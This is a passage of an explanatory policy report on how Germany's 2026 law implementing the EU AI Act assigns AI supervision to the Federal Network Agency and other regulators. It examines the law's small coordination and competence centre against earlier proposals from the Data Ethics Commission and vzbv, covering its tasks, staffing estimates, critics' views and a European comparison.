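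## Did the 2026 AI law create the centre under another name?

For AI, the law largely did create the proposed centre. Section 5 of the KI-MIG, Germany's law implementing the AI Act, sets up a central "coordination and competence centre" at the Federal Network Agency. Other authorities can ask it for expert help with complex decisions, which they still take themselves. It appears in the government's cost estimates as KoKIVO, an abbreviation of its German name. It closely resembles the centre that vzbv proposed in 2024, but it deals only with the AI Act, whereas the Data Ethics Commission wanted help with algorithmic systems of every kind. The government planned for it to have about four full-time staff.

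### What the AI Act requires of national authorities

Each member state had until 2 August 2025 to name at least one market surveillance authority and one notifying authority, which approves the bodies that certify products. According to the federal government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), market surveillance authorities enforce the bans on certain AI practices, the requirements for high-risk systems and the transparency duties. The European Commission is solely responsible for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots.

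The Act also limits a government's choice of authorities. If EU law already regulates a product, such as a machine or a medical device, the authority that checks the product normally checks the AI in it too. Financial supervisors normally check the AI used by banks and insurers. For AI used in policing, border control and the courts, the government must choose a data protection authority or a body that is just as independent.

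Article 77 comes closest to the Data Ethics Commission's idea, and vzbv had placed its hopes in it when it read the draft in 2021. The article applies to public bodies that protect fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination. Under the 2024 text, such a body can demand the documentation that the Act requires for certain high-risk systems. If the documents don't show whether the system has broken the law, the body can send the market surveillance authority a reasoned request for a technical test. The authority must then organise the test within a reasonable time and closely involve the body that requested it.

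### From the ministry's draft to the law in force

Germany missed the deadline by almost a year. The digital ministry's draft, BMDS (2025), dates from 11 September 2025, after the deadline had passed. The cabinet adopted the bill on 11 February 2026, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz's *Federal Government draft bill to implement EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, and the Bundestag first considered it on 20 March.

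The government had considered creating one authority for all AI, possibly through a treaty with the states, but rejected this mainly because it would take too long. It also rejected leaving all supervision to the states, since it wanted the Act applied uniformly. It compromised by keeping the existing regulators, making the Federal Network Agency responsible for the rest and adding a centre to support them all.

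The government's case for the centre was much the same as vzbv's. With so many authorities involved, each would need its own AI specialists, and there were not enough of them. The government therefore wanted to pool this expertise and make it available to existing authorities when they needed it. The main argument for the competence centre had thus become the official reason for a federal law nearly seven years after the Opinion.

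The Bundesrat, which represents the states, went further in its opinion of 27 March, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). It proposed making the Federal Network Agency responsible for AI in regulated products as well, and asked whether the agency could enforce all the bans on AI practices. According to the version printed for the Bundestag, the reason is that the states would otherwise have to build up additional expertise. The Bundesrat gave no figures in this passage, but unlike vzbv, the states were describing their own administrations.

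The Bundestag left product supervision with the existing authorities. But its digital committee added training and recommendations for inspections to the centre's tasks, according to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026). The committee also suggested a joint federal and state committee on AI, and required the government to evaluate the new structure within 18 months and again within three years. The governing CDU/CSU and SPD voted for the amended bill in committee, the AfD and the Greens voted against it, and the Left abstained.

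The Bundestag adopted the law on 11 June and the Bundesrat cleared it on 10 July, according to *The German AI Act Implementing Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Simmons & Simmons. The law appeared in the Federal Law Gazette on 28 July and took effect the next day.

### Who supervises what

Under the enacted *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), the Federal Network Agency is the market surveillance authority wherever the law names no other, including for AI in critical infrastructure, education and the management of workers. The agency is also Germany's point of contact and central complaints office for the AI Act, and it must run at least one regulatory sandbox, where companies can test new systems under supervision.

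Other authorities keep their own fields:

- Product safety authorities, most of them state bodies, check AI in the products they already supervise.
- BaFin checks AI directly connected with the regulated financial business of the firms it oversees, such as a bank's credit scoring.
- Authorities designated under state law check AI that media companies use for journalism or advertising.
- Each state decides who checks AI used by its own public bodies, including local government. The government accepted that a federal authority may not supervise them.

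An independent chamber within the agency handles high-risk AI in policing, migration, the courts and democratic processes. Its members are the agency's president and vice-presidents, and nobody may give them instructions. The government decided against giving this work to the data protection authorities, arguing that they focus on fundamental rights, have no experience of product regulation, and would compete with the agency for the same scarce specialists.

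Federal tax authorities are an odd exception. If the agency suspects that a tax authority's AI breaks the law, it needs the finance ministry's agreement before it can enforce the rules. If the two can't agree in time, the case passes to the ministry, which oversees the tax authority.

### What the centre must do

Section 5 gives the centre five tasks. The first is to support the responsible authorities "with expertise on request" in complex decisions under the AI Act. The centre must help market surveillance authorities, notifying authorities, the national accreditation body and the authorities that check AI built into machinery.

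Its second task is to coordinate these authorities and work towards uniform answers to legal questions that affect several sectors. It must also help with voluntary codes of conduct and involve civil society, trade unions, business, researchers and the states. It must provide training, general information and recommendations for inspections as needed. It may bring in other federal authorities and outside experts for individual cases.

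The first task includes two of the three conditions that Roth-Isigkeit set in his 2024 legal opinion, since it limits help to complex decisions and to cases where help is requested. Section 5 does not include the third, which is that the centre must explain its advice well enough for officials to form their own view. The centre could do so anyway, and probably should if it wants state authorities' decisions to be upheld in court.

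The table compares the centre with Recommendation 56, as the Opinion's summary describes it.

| Feature | Recommendation 56 | Centre under the KI-MIG |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise in one place | Technical and regulatory expertise in a national centre | A central pool of expertise, with outside experts where needed |
| Tests on request | Help with checking systems, procedure left open | Help on request in complex decisions, with no express mention of tests |
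| Who decides | Mainly the sectoral authorities | The responsible authority |
| Help for state authorities | Not mentioned | Yes, if they have duties under the KI-MIG |
| Systems covered | All algorithmic systems | AI systems, and only under the AI Act |
| Adviser separate from enforcer | Separate roles, location left open | Both in the Federal Network Agency |

### Where it falls short of the recommendation

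The biggest difference is scope. The government's explanation of the bill confines the new centre's work to the AI Act. An authority that suspects a simple formula of discriminating can't turn to the centre if the formula doesn't count as AI.

Some of the regulators that prompted the original proposal are also missing from the list of authorities the centre must help. The KI-MIG requires market surveillance authorities to involve the data protection authorities and the Federal Cartel Office when a case affects their work. But these bodies have no right of their own to the centre's help unless they are also responsible for market surveillance, for instance because a state has assigned it to them.

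In the fictional case of the lender whose program rates women as riskier, the state data protection authority could have gone straight to the centre vzbv originally wanted. Under the 2026 arrangements, if the lender is a bank and the program is a high-risk AI system, the authority would first ask for the documentation. If the documentation was not enough, it could use Article 77 to request a test from BaFin, which could then ask the centre for help. That route could work, but it is longer, and BaFin would have to organise a test for another regulator's case alongside its own work.

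Market surveillance authorities gained one tool that vzbv had called for in 2019. Section 11 of the law lets them use programming interfaces or other remote access for some inspections, and bring in outsiders to help with technical work. These powers belong to the authorities, so the centre would normally depend on the requesting authority to obtain the data.

The centre is located where vzbv wanted it in 2024, but this leaves a problem with independence. The KI-MIG expressly guarantees complete independence only to the chamber, although Martini and Botta read the AI Act as requiring it of all national AI authorities. Under the bill, the agency's AI posts are in an area that the digital ministry supervises, and the agency is expected to agree with the ministry on how the centre involves outside groups. A ministry could therefore try to influence advice to, say, a media regulator, which is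 supposed to keep its distance from the state, though the regulator would be free to reject the advice.

### Four posts

The government's cost estimate gives the clearest idea of how much help the centre could provide. It allows 384,000 minutes of work a year at €67.60 an hour, or about €433,000. Elsewhere in the bill, five posts at the federal institute for occupational safety correspond to 480,000 minutes, or 96,000 each. On that basis, the centre would have four full-time posts, all at the senior grade.

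The agency as a whole would need 43 posts for its work under the law, including administration, with about 18 of them for its own market surveillance. The same conversion gives roughly 170 full-time jobs for product surveillance in the states and almost 20 for market surveillance at BaFin. Four people could advise all these authorities on difficult points and put them in touch with specialists. They could hardly test systems routinely, since they must also coordinate the authorities and help draw up codes of conduct.

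The estimate for the centre includes no equipment. The centre might be able to share the IT budget of the agency's market surveillance, but the bill sets aside €850,000 for dedicated testing equipment, in the form of powerful workstations and analysis tools, at ZITiS, the federal office that develops technology for the security authorities. ZITiS houses a unit for assessing algorithms, for which the government planned eight posts, twice as many as for the centre. The Federal Network Agency may call on this unit as an outside expert, and the information security office, BSI, would also write expert reports. Much of the expertise would therefore be outside the centre, which would have to find the right people for each case.

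These figures are estimates of need and do not show how many people the agency has hired. The government wanted to cover the posts from existing ministry budgets and left the details to later budget negotiations. The estimate was made before the Bundestag added training and inspection guidance to the centre's duties. According to its report, the committee did not discuss costs.

### What the critics wanted changed

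Business groups mostly liked the centre, though they wanted different things from it. The German AI industry association, KI Bundesverband, welcomed it in its statement *Referentenentwurf Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) as a clear point of contact for companies, especially start-ups. That is a misunderstanding, or at least a generous reading, because the centre exists mainly to support authorities, and a separate section of the law makes the agency responsible for guiding companies.

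The digital industry association BVDW wanted a much stronger centre. Its *Position zur nationalen Durchführung der KI-Verordnung* (2026) proposed a body whose published decisions on legal questions common to several sectors would bind every supervisory authority. Companies would then be less likely to get different answers from different regulators, a risk Bitkom had pointed out in 2020.

The government wanted the centre to coordinate without power to give instructions, and the Bundestag did not change this. It suggested a committee of federal and state authorities but gave the committee no power to bind them. This leaves BVDW's problem partly unsolved, because an authority can hear the others' views and still decide differently. But binding decisions by a federal centre would conflict with the ban on mixed administration as Roth-Isigkeit reads it.

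Germany's chambers of commerce complained that companies could not easily tell which authority was responsible for them. As an example, DIHK (2026) pointed to a clause that seemed to turn the bodies that license insurance brokers and similar businesses into AI supervisors. The Bundestag added a sentence excluding these businesses from the clause, but companies still have to find the responsible authority in a long list. The process is easier for complainants, who can write to the Federal Network Agency, which must forward each complaint to the right place.

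Kilian (2026), a statement from business practice, supported choosing the Federal Network Agency because effective enforcement needs equally close supervision throughout Germany. The agency can ensure this for its own cases, but the centre can only encourage it elsewhere.

vzbv used its statement to the Bundestag that March to press for consumers' rights. vzbv's *Verbraucher:innen bei KI-Aufsicht berücksichtigen!* (2026) asked the legislator to make clear that market surveillance includes people's right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI. The committee made no such change. The law does allow fines of up to €50,000 when an operator fails to give an explanation, so authorities can punish a breach, but their duty to look for one is less clear.

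### Practice so far, and a European comparison

Since 2022, Klaus Müller, vzbv's former director, has been president of the Federal Network Agency, which has to build the centre.

The agency's most visible work so far is for companies. Its announcement of 29 July (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026) describes an AI Service Desk that was already running when the law took effect. The desk offers guidance on the AI Act, help with training and an online tool that gives a first estimate of a system's risk level. Public authorities can use the desk, but it is aimed particularly at small firms and start-ups. The announcement says only that the centre "will support" other authorities and reports no cases in which it has done so, as would be expected on the law's first day.

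The European Commission already has a technical support body of this kind, the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, which it launched in Seville in April 2023 as part of its in-house research service. The centre's scientists and engineers help the Commission enforce the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. They analyse how the largest platforms and search engines recommend or rank content, and they assist with inspections.

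In one respect the European centre is closer to what the Data Ethics Commission wanted, because it examines algorithms whether or not they count as AI. Its job is also much simpler, because it works for a single enforcer, which is part of the same institution and can demand the data itself. The German centre has to serve federal and state authorities in many fields, and must leave each of them free to disagree with it.
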